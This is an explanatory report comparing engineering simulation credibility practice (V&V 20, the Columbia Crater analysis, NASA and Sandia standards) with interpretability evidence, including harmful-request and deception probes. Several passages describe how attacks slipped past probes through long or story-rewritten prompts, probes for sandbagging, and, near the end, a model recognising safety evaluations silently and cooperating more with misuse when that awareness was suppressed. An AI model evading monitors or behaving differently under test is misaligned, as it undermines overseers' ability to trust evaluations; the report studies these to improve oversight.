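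Suppose a signal stays at 0 during the first of two steps and rises to 1 during the second. The gradient is 6 in the first step and 2 in the second. EAP-IG gives a score of 1 × (6 + 2)/2 = 4, while CEAP gives 6 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. CEAP ignores the gradient of 6 because the signal wasn't changing then. Wu, Tonin and Cevher prove that when a network's output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP's scoring ranks the branches in the same order as exact patching, and that EAP-IG's may not. Across samples of 1,000 prompts from the same pool, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

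With CEAP, the discovered circuits still differed between sentence templates. When researchers found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups with almost no overlap. The researchers argue that the network uses different circuits for different templates. In engineering terms, this is variability in the network, which better estimates can describe more accurately but not reduce.

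The study also explains some of the absurd faithfulness scores for individual sentences. Faithfulness is usually a ratio, and on some sentences the denominator, the network's own logit difference, is close to zero. If the network's logit difference is 0.02 and the circuit's is 0.42, the circuit is 2,100% faithful. V&V 20 subtracts instead, giving an *E* of 0.40, which describes the mismatch more sensibly.

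### Intervals for researchers who keep looking

An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. Many researchers check the results as they come in, and stop when they look convincing or switch to cases where the circuit seems weak. Each check is another chance for a lucky result, so the interval misses the true value more than 5% of the time. Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, corrects for this.

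The researcher first defines the average to be estimated by specifying a score between 0 and 1, a population of prompts, and a population of interventions. The method then produces a new interval after every test. It guarantees at least a 95% probability that *all* of these intervals contain the true average, so the researcher can stop testing at any point, for any reason.

A simple way to achieve this is to divide the 5% among all the possible stopping points. The interval after *n* tests gets an error allowance of 6 × 0.05/(π²*n*²), and these allowances add up to 0.05 even if the tests go on forever. This makes the interval wider. After 2,000 tests it is the estimate ± 0.070, whereas the same formula with a sample size fixed in advance gives ± 0.030.

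Asiaee also uses a betting method that gives a tighter interval. For each possible value *m* of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against *m*. After each score *B*, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + *λ*(*B* − *m*), where *λ* is a stake that depends only on earlier scores. If *m* is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The method therefore rules out any *m* for which the money reaches 20 units. It rules out wrong values quickly when the scores vary little. For circuits in GPT-2 small, 2,000 tests gave an interval of about ± 0.005.

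Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose a failure, then give those results less weight to avoid biasing the average. If they pick an intervention twice as often as it would be drawn from the stated population, each of its results counts half. They still draw a fixed share of the tests from that population, which stops any single weight from becoming too large.

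The guarantee holds only if the prompts are independent draws from the stated population, so the researcher can steer the interventions but not the prompts. The researcher also has to decide how to pick each intervention before seeing its score, and can't change the score or the populations halfway through. Someone who tests many circuits and reports the best one needs a stricter error allowance for each.

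In a simulation with 500 runs, Asiaee checked the results after every 10 tests and stopped once the 95% betting interval excluded a chosen value. The intervals contained the true average 96.6% of the time. Steering the sampling didn't save any tests, however, as purely random sampling had the lowest median number of tests needed both to show that an explanation was poor and to show that one was good.

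Asiaee then tested five indirect-object circuits with 3 to 13 heads. Each circuit's score is the share of the normal behaviour that returns when researchers copy the circuit's values from the normal prompt into a run on an altered one. The 13-head circuit scored 0.972, and Asiaee needed 357 tests to establish that its true average was at least 0.95. With the simpler intervals, 2,000 tests were not enough.

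The intervals are narrow and valid, but the 3-head circuit scored 0.964, so the measure barely distinguishes it from one four times as large. The method also requires a score between 0 and 1, so a circuit that recovers 200% of the behaviour on some sentence counts as recovering 100%. This hides the overshoots that troubled Miller and colleagues.

A second experiment shows how much the stated interventions matter. Asiaee compared a small network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version of it by swapping internal values between pairs of images. The two networks agreed 98.4% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

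### Circuits that survive small edits

Certified Interventional Fidelity takes a circuit as given and measures it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, instead try to make the search more stable. They run any discovery method on 1,000 random subsets of the dataset, each formed by deleting each example with probability *p*. They certify a component as in the circuit if more than a share *τ* of the runs include it, and as out if more than *τ* exclude it. Any other component is undecided, and they leave it out of the circuit.

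A component that is certified in or out of the circuit is guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, to keep that status after any *r* edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. The radius *r* is log(1.5 − *τ*)/log *p*, rounded down. The guarantee holds only if the discovery method does not depend on the order of the examples.

The formula follows from counting votes. In the main vision experiments, *p* is 0.6 and *τ* is 0.95. An edited example can change a run's vote only if the run keeps that example, which happens 40% of the time. One edit can lower a component's support from 95% to 55% at worst, which is still a majority. With two edits, 64% of runs keep at least one edited example, and support could fall to 31%, which is no longer a majority, so the radius is 1.

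This argument supports a weaker guarantee than the stated one. It protects the majority vote on each certified component, but not the exact circuit. A majority of the runs would still include the component, but 55% is well below the 95% needed for certification. If researchers repeated the whole procedure on the edited dataset, the component could become undecided and drop out. An edit could also bring an undecided component into the circuit, because undecided components have no guarantee.

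A radius of 1 is also small compared with the changes that Méloux and colleagues tested, since resampling 1,000 prompts with replacement leaves out about 370 of them. Anani and colleagues report radii of up to 59 on larger datasets, but reaching that radius at the same *τ* requires deleting about 99% of the examples in every run.

The practical results don't depend on the guarantee. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, certified circuits reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the network's connections, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG. On the later-year task, the figures were 1% and 4%. Anani and colleagues tuned *p* and *τ* for each language task and reported the best setting, so these reductions in circuit size may be somewhat overstated.

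On a set of difficult photographs, Anani and colleagues found that the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. They take this as evidence that the circuits capture the concept. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would get a perfect score for crocodiles. In V&V 20's terms, the circuits' accuracy is the simulation result *S* (0.94), the network's accuracy is the experimental data *D* (0.07), and the comparison error *E* is 0.87. The circuits may classify these photographs better than the network does, but they are badly wrong as an explanation of what the network does with them.

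### A precise answer of the wrong form

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error from three other problems. Even the best explanation of the chosen kind may fit the network poorly, several explanations may fit it equally well, or the measured quantity may not be the one the claim is about. Confidence intervals address only estimation error. Asiaee accepts this limit and says the method cannot show whether an explanation captures the right causal structure.

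Suppose that half of all prompts rely entirely on connection A and the other half entirely on connection B. Each connection has an effect of 1 on its own prompts and 0 on the rest. With 10,000 prompts, a researcher would estimate an average effect of 0.50 for each, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.51. The interval is correct for the average, but no single prompt has an effect near 0.50. Certified Circuits would include both connections in almost every run, and a circuit containing both would match the network perfectly. The researcher could take all of these results as evidence that the network combines A and B to do the task, although it uses only one of them on each prompt.

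More prompts would only narrow the interval. The researcher would have to look at the individual effects, see that they cluster at 0 and 1, and change the explanation. Engineers also revise a model when it leaves something out. The worked example in V&V 20 concerns heat flowing through a tube with metal fins. After the first comparison, ASME adds a term for the imperfect contact between fin and tube, then repeats the whole comparison with the new model. A researcher who finds two groups of prompts could likewise propose a circuit for each group and test both circuits on prompts that weren't used to find them.

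## The Columbia accident and use outside the tested range

A confidence interval covers only the kind of prompts a researcher sampled, but people often want to use a finding on other kinds. Engineers are similarly tempted to use simulations outside the range they have tested. In January 2003, engineers estimated the damage to the space shuttle Columbia with a tool they had tested only on much smaller impacts. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. Developers face a similar problem with probes, which they now use to catch harmful requests that may look nothing like the training examples.

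### A formula for small impacts

About 81 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam came off the shuttle's external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Fragile tiles protected the underside of the wing from heat, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) protected its leading edge. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), analysts at Boeing, a NASA contractor, used a formula called Crater to estimate how deep the foam would have gone into a tile:

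*p* = 0.0195 × (*L*/*d*)⁰·⁴⁵ × *d* × *ρ*⁰·²⁷ × (*V* − *V*₀)²ᐟ³ ÷ (*S*¹ᐟ⁴ × *τ*¹ᐟ⁶)

Here *p* is the depth, and *L*, *d* and *ρ* are the length, diameter and density of the debris. *V* is the part of its velocity directed straight into the tile, and *V*₀ is the velocity needed to break the tile's coating. *S* and *τ* are the tile's compressive strength and density.

Engineers wrote the first version of the formula in 1966 for micrometeoroids hitting Apollo spacecraft, and adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. They normally used it to judge whether small pieces of ice would be a danger at launch. The Board calls 0.0195 an "empirical constant". The formula's units match only if that constant has fractional units, which is typical of a formula fitted to test results rather than derived from physics. For debris of a given shape and speed, the predicted depth is proportional to the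 debris's diameter. Only tests can show whether real tiles behave that way for large debris.

### 400 times the largest test

| | Tested range or stated limit | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Length | Up to 1 inch | About 20 inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 |
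| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 |
| Target | Single tiles of one type | That type and another |

The foam's proportions, density and speed were within the formula's limits, but its diameter was three times the limit. Its length was about 20 times the maximum that the Board gives for the tests, but the Board lists no length limit for the formula itself. An engineer who checked each input against the formula's limits would therefore have found only the diameter out of range. The foam's volume, which isn't in the formula, was 400 times the largest tested. During the flight, the team thought it might be as much as 640 times the largest tested.

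### Two alarming answers

Crater predicted that the foam would penetrate deeper than the tile's thickness, which would expose the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result because the formula ignores the tile's denser, stronger lower layer, and because Crater had predicted more damage than occurred in the calibration tests.

The first reason is fair, though it doesn't show how much foam the lower layer could stop. The second is another extrapolation. Engineers had measured Crater's error on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and they assumed the formula would still overestimate the damage from a piece 400 times as large. The Board describes Crater's precision outside its validated limits as unknown, so the formula could have overestimated or underestimated the damage.

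For the RCC panels, the analysts used a similar formula, calibrated in 1984 with cylinders of ice of about 2.3 cubic inches each. It predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at impact angles above 15 degrees. The team considered 15 possible strikes, one of which hit the RCC, at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that it would not penetrate at that angle. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody did further analysis of the RCC.

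The foam had hit the RCC. In July 2003, investigators fired a 1.67-pound piece of foam at a leading-edge panel at 777 feet per second, and Warwick reported in *Flight International* that it punched a hole 16 inches square. The unadjusted RCC prediction was therefore closer to the truth than the engineers' correction, but the formula might have been right by luck. The accident didn't test Crater's tile prediction, because the fatal damage was to the RCC.

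### What a better formula would not have fixed

In findings published by Spaceflight Now, the Board called Crater and NASA's other tools inadequate for judging debris damage. It also described failures that had little to do with the formula. The analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it on such a large piece of foam, but didn't consult more experienced colleagues.

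Engineers and managers made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit. The pictures would have replaced some of the extrapolation with observation, but NASA's managers turned the requests down. The engineers heard that they had to show a "mandatory need", but they couldn't do that without knowing the damage, which they wanted the pictures to show.

At 7 a.m. on 24 January, the engineers told the manager of the Mission Evaluation Room that they had used Crater far outside its database. An hour later, that manager gave the shuttle's senior managers an oral summary without the engineers' charts. The manager mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris and where it had hit, and described Crater as the official evaluation tool without giving its tested range. Nobody asked a technical question, and the minutes didn't mention the foam.

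The engineers had also concluded that their analysis showed no danger to the flight, so even a full briefing would have included both a serious warning and a reassuring conclusion.

### What NASA requires now

In *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues trace the agency's modelling standard to a team that looked for lessons from the Columbia report. According to NASA slides (2010), five of the agency's ten centres objected to the proposed standard in 2008, but NASA adopted it that July. The latest revision is NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024), and a NASA handbook (2026) explains how to comply with it.

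The standard defines a model's *domain of validation* as the region of inputs for which its results "compare favorably" with the real system or another accepted reference. Developers must record that domain, and users must record whether the model suits their proposed use. Anyone who uses the model outside the domain must attach a warning, called a placard, explaining which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this affects the results.

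Decision-makers must receive explicit warnings about violated assumptions and limits. They must also receive an estimate of the uncertainty, as a number or a description, or a statement in the report that there isn't one.

Modellers also have to assess factors that affect credibility, which the 2024 revision divides into two groups. The factors for the model itself are the origin of its data, verification, validation, technical review and the management of its development. The factors for a particular set of results are the suitability of the use, the origin of the inputs, uncertainty, robustness to small changes, technical review and the management of the analysis. The assessment makes weak evidence visible, but the standard sets no pass mark and doesn't forbid anyone to use that evidence.

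A placard on the Columbia analysis could have stated that the foam had 400 times the tested volume and three times the permitted diameter, and that Crater's error at that size was unknown. This would have shown the senior managers the most important fact about the analysis, but it would not have made them ask for pictures.

### Probes on unfamiliar prompts

A probe's validation domain is the range of examples on which researchers have checked its outputs. Its application domain is whatever people send to the deployed model.

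In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. In one experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, the harmful examples came from ForbiddenQuestions and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary requests. The probe was 99.4% accurate on new examples from the same two datasets, but it caught only 7.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 15.2% of those in AdvBench. Across seven models and two training sets, the probes caught at most 43.4% of the prompts in either HarmBench or AdvBench.

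These figures are for a fixed threshold. Every prompt in HarmBench is harmful, so a probe that classified every prompt as harmless would score zero. A probe with a badly placed threshold might still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, in which case moving the threshold would recover much of its accuracy.

Other studies therefore report AUROC, which depends only on how the probe ranks the examples, needs no threshold, and is 0.5 at chance. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading scenarios, and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Probes trained on the new scenarios scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the network's internal values did contain the information, but the original probe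 had learned to read it in a way that didn't transfer.

### Why long prompts defeated a probe

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on both short and long ones. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. The researchers made the long ordinary prompts by surrounding each request with computer code, which brought the average length to more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long attacks in a similar way.

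| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (learned weighted average) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Best ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

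The first probe failed because it averaged scores over all the tokens in a prompt, so many ordinary tokens could outweigh the few in an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attack tokens score +3, ordinary tokens score −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. A prompt with 100 tokens of each kind averages +1, so the probe raises an alarm. If the same 100 attack tokens are in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.9996, and the probe misses the attack.

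Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely in longer prompts. If each ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, independently of the others, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance and one of 900,000 has a 59% chance. The ten-token window is a compromise that averages scores locally, so one odd token matters less, and then takes the highest average.

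The ten-token window helped with prompt length. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute as training it on short ones. The window did not help with every other change, and the probe that used it missed 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as part of a story.

### Do interpretable features transfer better?

If researchers could see which features a probe uses, they might keep the ones that represent harm and discard those that reflect coincidences in the training set. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea with sparse autoencoders. They trained probes to detect harmful intent and tested them on new types of jailbreak. They expected a probe that used a few interpretable dictionary entries to be less likely to learn such coincidences than an ordinary linear probe that used all the internal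 values. The ordinary probes performed almost perfectly, and the autoencoder probes did worse. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested the same hypothesis in several difficult settings. The autoencoders sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

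Yoo and Skapars had more success with a different set of directions. They took the 100 principal components of the training data, the directions along which the internal values vary most. For each component, a language model read the training examples at both extremes, described the difference, and rated how likely that difference was to carry over to other kinds of deception. They then trained a new probe using only the 19 components with the highest rating.

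This raised the score on the harder insider-trading scenario from 0.706 to 0.881, and on sandbagging from 0.606 to 0.662. A search that used labels from the new scenarios reached 0.929 and 0.832, so the descriptions closed 78% of the gap on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging. The improvement on insider trading is substantial, and the ratings used no data from the new scenarios. But the study covers one network and one training set, and Yoo and Skapars didn't remove the components from the running network to check that they do what the descriptions say.

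### What could justify extrapolating

An engineer who has tested a wing at one load can often predict its deflection at a load 50% higher. This works because the forces balance at both loads, and the deflection stays proportional to the load until the metal starts to deform permanently. Engineers can find that point by pulling small samples of the metal, so they have some idea of how far they can extrapolate.

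The Columbia engineers had a physical law that holds outside the tested range for only part of their problem. The formula for kinetic energy gives about 15,700 foot-pounds for the foam in the July test, and it works just as well for a crumb of foam. But it doesn't predict how a panel will break. For that they relied on Crater, which is closer to an interpretability probe than to the beam equations because its curves were fitted to small impacts.

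Without a comparable law, interpretability researchers can widen the training data until it covers the new prompts, as Kramár and colleagues did with long prompts. They can also look at how well a probe has done on datasets it wasn't trained on. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) used 13 sets of prompts, repeatedly leaving one out of training and testing the probe on it. The paper cites earlier work by Fomin in which the AUROC of similar classifiers was 8 to 16 points out of 100 lower on this kind of test than on ordinary ones. Results from such tests are a reasonable forecast for a fourteenth dataset if that dataset resembles the first 13, but an attacker has good reason to use prompts that don't resemble them.

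A stronger argument would be based on how the target network works. If a probe reads the values the network itself uses to recognise a harmful request, and the network recognises new requests in the same way, the probe should work on them too. Researchers would have to test both conditions by intervening on the network, and the second could easily fail, since attention heads can have different roles in different tasks.

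Researchers also need to know what counts as a new kind of prompt. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained to detect a small Qwen model's lies about geography. The probe also perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template, in which case the new subjects were not outside its range.

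A NASA-style placard for a probe would therefore be hard to complete. A developer could describe prompt length as "trained on fewer than 10,000 tokens, used on 900,000", but there is no unit for how much a new jailbreak differs from the old ones.

### Has knowing the mechanism predicted a failure?

The clearest case is the dilution of attacks in long prompts, which anyone could have predicted from the formula for the average. But that prediction requires understanding only the probe's own arithmetic, not Gemini. Even here, verbal reasoning can go wrong. Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe raises too many alarms on long prompts, but in their results it raised no alarms on ordinary long prompts and missed most of the attacks.

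Wang, Wei and colleagues suspected that their probes relied on phrasing and alarming words, so they had a language model replace the harmful parts of prompts and keep the grammar. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". A probe for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the original AdvBench prompts, wrongly flagged 79% of the harmless versions. When the researchers rephrased those versions, it flagged only 4%. Probes also wrongly flagged 40–80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

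That is good evidence that an account of what a probe detects can predict some of its mistakes. But alarming words don't explain why the earlier probes missed so many attacks in HarmBench and AdvBench, which are full of such words. Those probes may have learned to separate questions from commands. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of commands, so the probes could have grouped AdvBench with Alpaca. This is a guess made after seeing the results, but researchers could test it by rewriting the AdvBench commands as questions.

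David and Fomin report that Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to find features that identified the source dataset, but these shortcuts did not causally account for the 8-to-16-point drop. David and Fomin also improved probes by asking the network, just before the probe takes its reading, to classify the prompt. In Llama, the average gain depended little on what the labels meant. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" raised the average AUROC by 3.6 points, compared with 3.8 points for "malicious" and "benign". The meaningful labels had a clear advantage only when the probe had to keep false alarms very rare.

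Researchers have predicted some failures from what a probe reads or how it combines scores, and Yoo and Skapars partly predicted which directions would transfer. None of these studies used a tested explanation of the target network to forecast which new dataset a probe would fail on. Researchers could try this by recording the AUROC they expect on each of several unseen datasets, then comparing their forecasts with simple ones based on how many words each dataset shares with the training data. If the explanation did no better than word overlap, it would be a poor reason to trust the probe on unlabelled prompts.

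## Credibility assessments of simulations and of interpretability findings

People who act on a simulation rarely have time to study every test behind it. Engineers therefore use credibility assessments, which are structured judgements of how much evidence supports relying on a model for a stated use. NASA's modelling standard requires one. Sandia National Laboratories, which uses simulations in its work on US nuclear weapons, has published a scheme detailed enough to try on an interpretability finding such as a circuit.

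### Six scores for a simulation

Oberkampf and colleagues call the scheme the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM). An assessor scores a simulation project from 0 to 3 on six elements. Two of them are how much of the real object's shape and detail the model includes, and how far its equations come from physical laws rather than fits to data. The other four are code verification, solution verification, validation and uncertainty quantification.

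| Element | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | Major parts defined, much simplified | Every part as built, including gaps and fasteners |
| Physics and material model fidelity | Some models based on physics, with calibration on related systems | All models based on physics, with very little calibration |
| Code verification | Routine software tests and a few known-answer tests | Measured order of convergence for every important algorithm |
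| Solution verification | A rough idea of the numerical error | Small numerical error in every important result, and independent analysts have reproduced the main runs |
| Validation | Comparisons with experiments that are imprecise or not directly relevant | Comparisons for every important quantity, on parts and on the whole, in relevant conditions |
| Uncertainty quantification | Variability and lack of knowledge lumped together | The two kept apart throughout, with no major assumptions |

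Level 0 means that the team relied on judgement alone. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it, so a team that has measured orders of convergence but never runs routine software tests can't reach level 2 for code verification. Assessors may give fractional scores, such as 1.5 for a project that meets half of the extra requirements for level 2.

Someone has to review the work from level 2 upwards, but the Sandia report is inconsistent about who should do so at level 2. Its summary requires an external group. The main text requires an internal one, and its descriptions of the individual elements also allow an informal or internal review. The main text is probably the better guide because it is more detailed. An assessor who had read only the summary would give some projects lower scores.

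Validation and uncertainty quantification can each score at most two levels above the lower of the two verification scores. The scale ends at 3, so this limit matters only when a verification score is below 1. A team that has never estimated its numerical error can still score 2 for validation, which seems generous given how easily two errors can cancel.

### Why not to average them

In the report's main example, a project scores [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0], in the order of the table. Its physics is fairly good, but nobody has estimated the numerical error or the uncertainty of the prediction.

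The average score is 0.83, which shows none of this. An invented project with scores of [0, 0, 2, 2, 1, 0] has the same average but the opposite problem, a well-tested code applied to a crude model. Oberkampf and colleagues compare averaging the elements to calculating a chain's strength by averaging the strength of its links. The levels rank projects within one element, but a level of code verification isn't necessarily worth the same as a level of geometric detail.

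They recommend against combining the scores. But they have found that pressure to condense information for decision-makers can be irresistible, so anyone who does combine the scores should report the minimum, average and maximum. In the example, these are 0, 0.83 and 2. A decision-maker who sees the zero should ask what is missing.

The scores rate the evidence for the predictions, not their accuracy. Oberkampf and colleagues report that users often mistakenly take a rising score to mean greater accuracy. Suppose the team in the example runs the simulation several times with different weld strengths, and its last score rises from 0 to 1. The prediction is no more accurate, but the decision-maker now knows how much it depends on the welds. A simulation could even score 3 for validation while disagreeing badly with experiments, if the team had measured the disagreement thoroughly. Solution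 verification is an exception, because its higher levels require the numerical error to be small.

Sandia has had trouble using the scheme consistently. In *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model*, Hills, Witkowski and colleagues (2013) reported concerns, even after two revisions of the scheme, that assessments differed in approach and rigour and seemed to have little impact. Training slides by Eckert, Mullins and colleagues (2019) present the PCMM as a tool for planning and communication, not "an absolute number or a score". Analysts, experimenters and managers meet to discuss each element, perhaps for an hour, and list the evidence they have and what they still need.

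### How much evidence is enough

A score on the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM) doesn't establish whether the evidence is sufficient. In the report's example, the project needs scores of [2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3] on the model's six elements. It meets two of these requirements and falls three levels short on uncertainty quantification. But the PCMM has no procedure for deriving such requirements from the decision the simulation is meant to support.

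ASME published a procedure for assessing the credibility of medical device simulations in *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), usually called V&V 40. The engineer first states the question the simulation will help answer, and then its *context of use*, the part the simulation will play in the answer. The engineer then judges the model's influence (how much the decision depends on the simulation compared with other evidence) and the consequence of a wrong decision. Together these determine the model risk. The higher the risk, the more rigorous the evidence has to be on each of 13 factors, which range from software quality to the relevance of the validation tests.

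For example, a company might simulate several designs of a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, to decide which to test on a fatigue machine. The simulation has little influence on patient safety, because the machine will reveal a weak design. If the company uses the same simulation to replace the machine test, it has a great deal of influence, and a fractured stent could kill someone. The company therefore needs much better evidence for the second use.

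The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied the same two factors to AI in draft guidance issued in January 2025, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. It covers AI models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and sets out seven steps:

1. Define the question.
2. Define the context of use.
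3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

In one of the FDA's examples, an AI model is used to decide which trial participants can safely go home after a dose of a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. The model risk is high because nothing else informs the decision and a mistake could be fatal. In another example, an AI system checks how full the vials of an injectable drug are, but the system has less influence because the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials independently.

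A company whose evidence is too weak can collect more, add safeguards, or reduce the model's influence by bringing in other information, rather than abandon the model. The FDA is concerned with the AI model's outputs rather than with explanations of its internal workings, but the concepts of influence and consequence apply equally well to explanations.

### Scoring a circuit

Two of the PCMM's elements don't transfer well to circuits. Engineers have to approximate a missile's geometry, but circuit researchers run the actual network. Their explanation is the only simplification, so the first element becomes a question of how much of the network's computation the explanation leaves out.

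The second element has almost no meaning in interpretability. Its top level requires well-accepted physical principles that justify any extrapolation, and interpretability has no such principles. Researchers can still ask how much they fitted an explanation to their data, but that question belongs under validation.

For code verification, tests on compiled networks can stand in for measured orders of convergence.

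The table gives scores for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small on the other five elements. This report proposed the scores, not Sandia or the circuit's discoverers. The first column covers only the evidence in Wang et al. (2022), and the second adds the later studies.

| Element | 2022 paper | With later studies | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | 1 | 1 | The explanation gives jobs to 26 heads but keeps every MLP without explaining it |
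| Code verification | 0 | 0.5 | Public code without known-answer tests; Miller and colleagues later tested discovery methods on two compiled networks |
| Solution verification | 0 | 1 | Averages from about seven sentences per template; Miller and colleagues later found that the score kept rising with more |
| Validation | 1.5 | 2 | Tests of both the heads and the whole circuit, without error ranges; later studies measured the spread and applied stricter tests |
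| Uncertainty quantification | 0 | 1 | A single score without a range; later studies varied the sentences, the ablation and the search |

The minimum score rose from 0 to 0.5, the average from 0.5 to 1.1 and the maximum from 1.5 to 2. Over the same period the finding came to look weaker, because its faithfulness score turned out to depend heavily on the ablation and the circuit failed stricter tests. The later studies still raised the validation score because they measured the circuit's mismatch with the network more thoroughly. The higher scores therefore don't mean that the circuit became more accurate.

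Another assessor could reasonably rate several rows half a level higher or lower. The rating for code verification is the most doubtful, because a discovery method can find the right connections in a compiled network even if no one has tested the script that produced a published result.

### Three uses for the same evidence

Whether those scores are high enough depends on how the circuit will be used. The table compares them with the levels that three uses might reasonably require. This report also proposes the required levels, following V&V 40's reasoning about influence and consequence.

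| Element | Evidence now | Forming a hypothesis | Debugging a model | Claiming that a model is safe to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Code verification | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Solution verification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Validation | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Uncertainty quantification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A researcher who uses the circuit to form a hypothesis about a newer model risks wasting only a few weeks, so even the evidence from 2022 was enough for that purpose.

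Suppose a model confuses the names in customers' letters, and a developer debugging it uses a circuit like the indirect-object circuit to choose which heads to adjust. The circuit has only moderate influence on the decision, because the developer can run the altered model on thousands of letters and see whether it still makes the mistake. The developer still needs good validation on that kind of text, because the same heads may do other jobs. The evidence for the indirect-object circuit nearly meets this standard but falls half a level short on code verification. The developer could close that gap in an afternoon by testing the patching script on a compiled network.

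The third use requires much stronger evidence. Suppose a company argued that its model could not help anyone build a weapon, because researchers had found the circuit responsible and disabled it. If the company had no other evidence, the circuit finding would have the greatest possible influence on the decision, and a mistake could be catastrophic. Evidence of the same quality as that for the indirect-object circuit would fall short on every row, by one to two and a half levels.

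The company could also do what the FDA suggests and reduce the circuit's influence by adding other evidence. So anyone deciding how good interpretability evidence has to be for a release first needs to know how much of the argument depends on it.

### Interpretability in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published more of this kind of argument than most developers. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about the risk from misalignment, which is, roughly, a model acting in ways that a reasonable, fully informed person would find clearly objectionable. None of the eight claims is that researchers understand how the models work.

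The third claim is that severe misalignment is very unlikely to be both widespread in a model's behaviour and unknown to Anthropic. It rests on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an alignment assessment.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used interpretability to support a subsidiary claim, that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment. It listed "exploratory interpretability" among several reasons to think so. The others included the model's unreliability on complex tasks, tests of its ability to commit sabotage or hide messages, and exercises with deliberately flawed models.

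The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic assessed in April 2026, gives an example of such work. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model.) Yalvaçer writes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that researchers looked in the model's internal values for signs that it recognised a test without saying so, then suppressed those signs to see whether its behaviour changed.

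*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the same card, describes a test about a darknet marketplace in which the model refused the request on ethical grounds, while a tool that translates internal values into text indicated that the model had recognised an adversarial safety evaluation. The notes also report that when researchers suppressed directions associated with being tested or monitored, the model cooperated more with human misuse and harmful instructions, but the change had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

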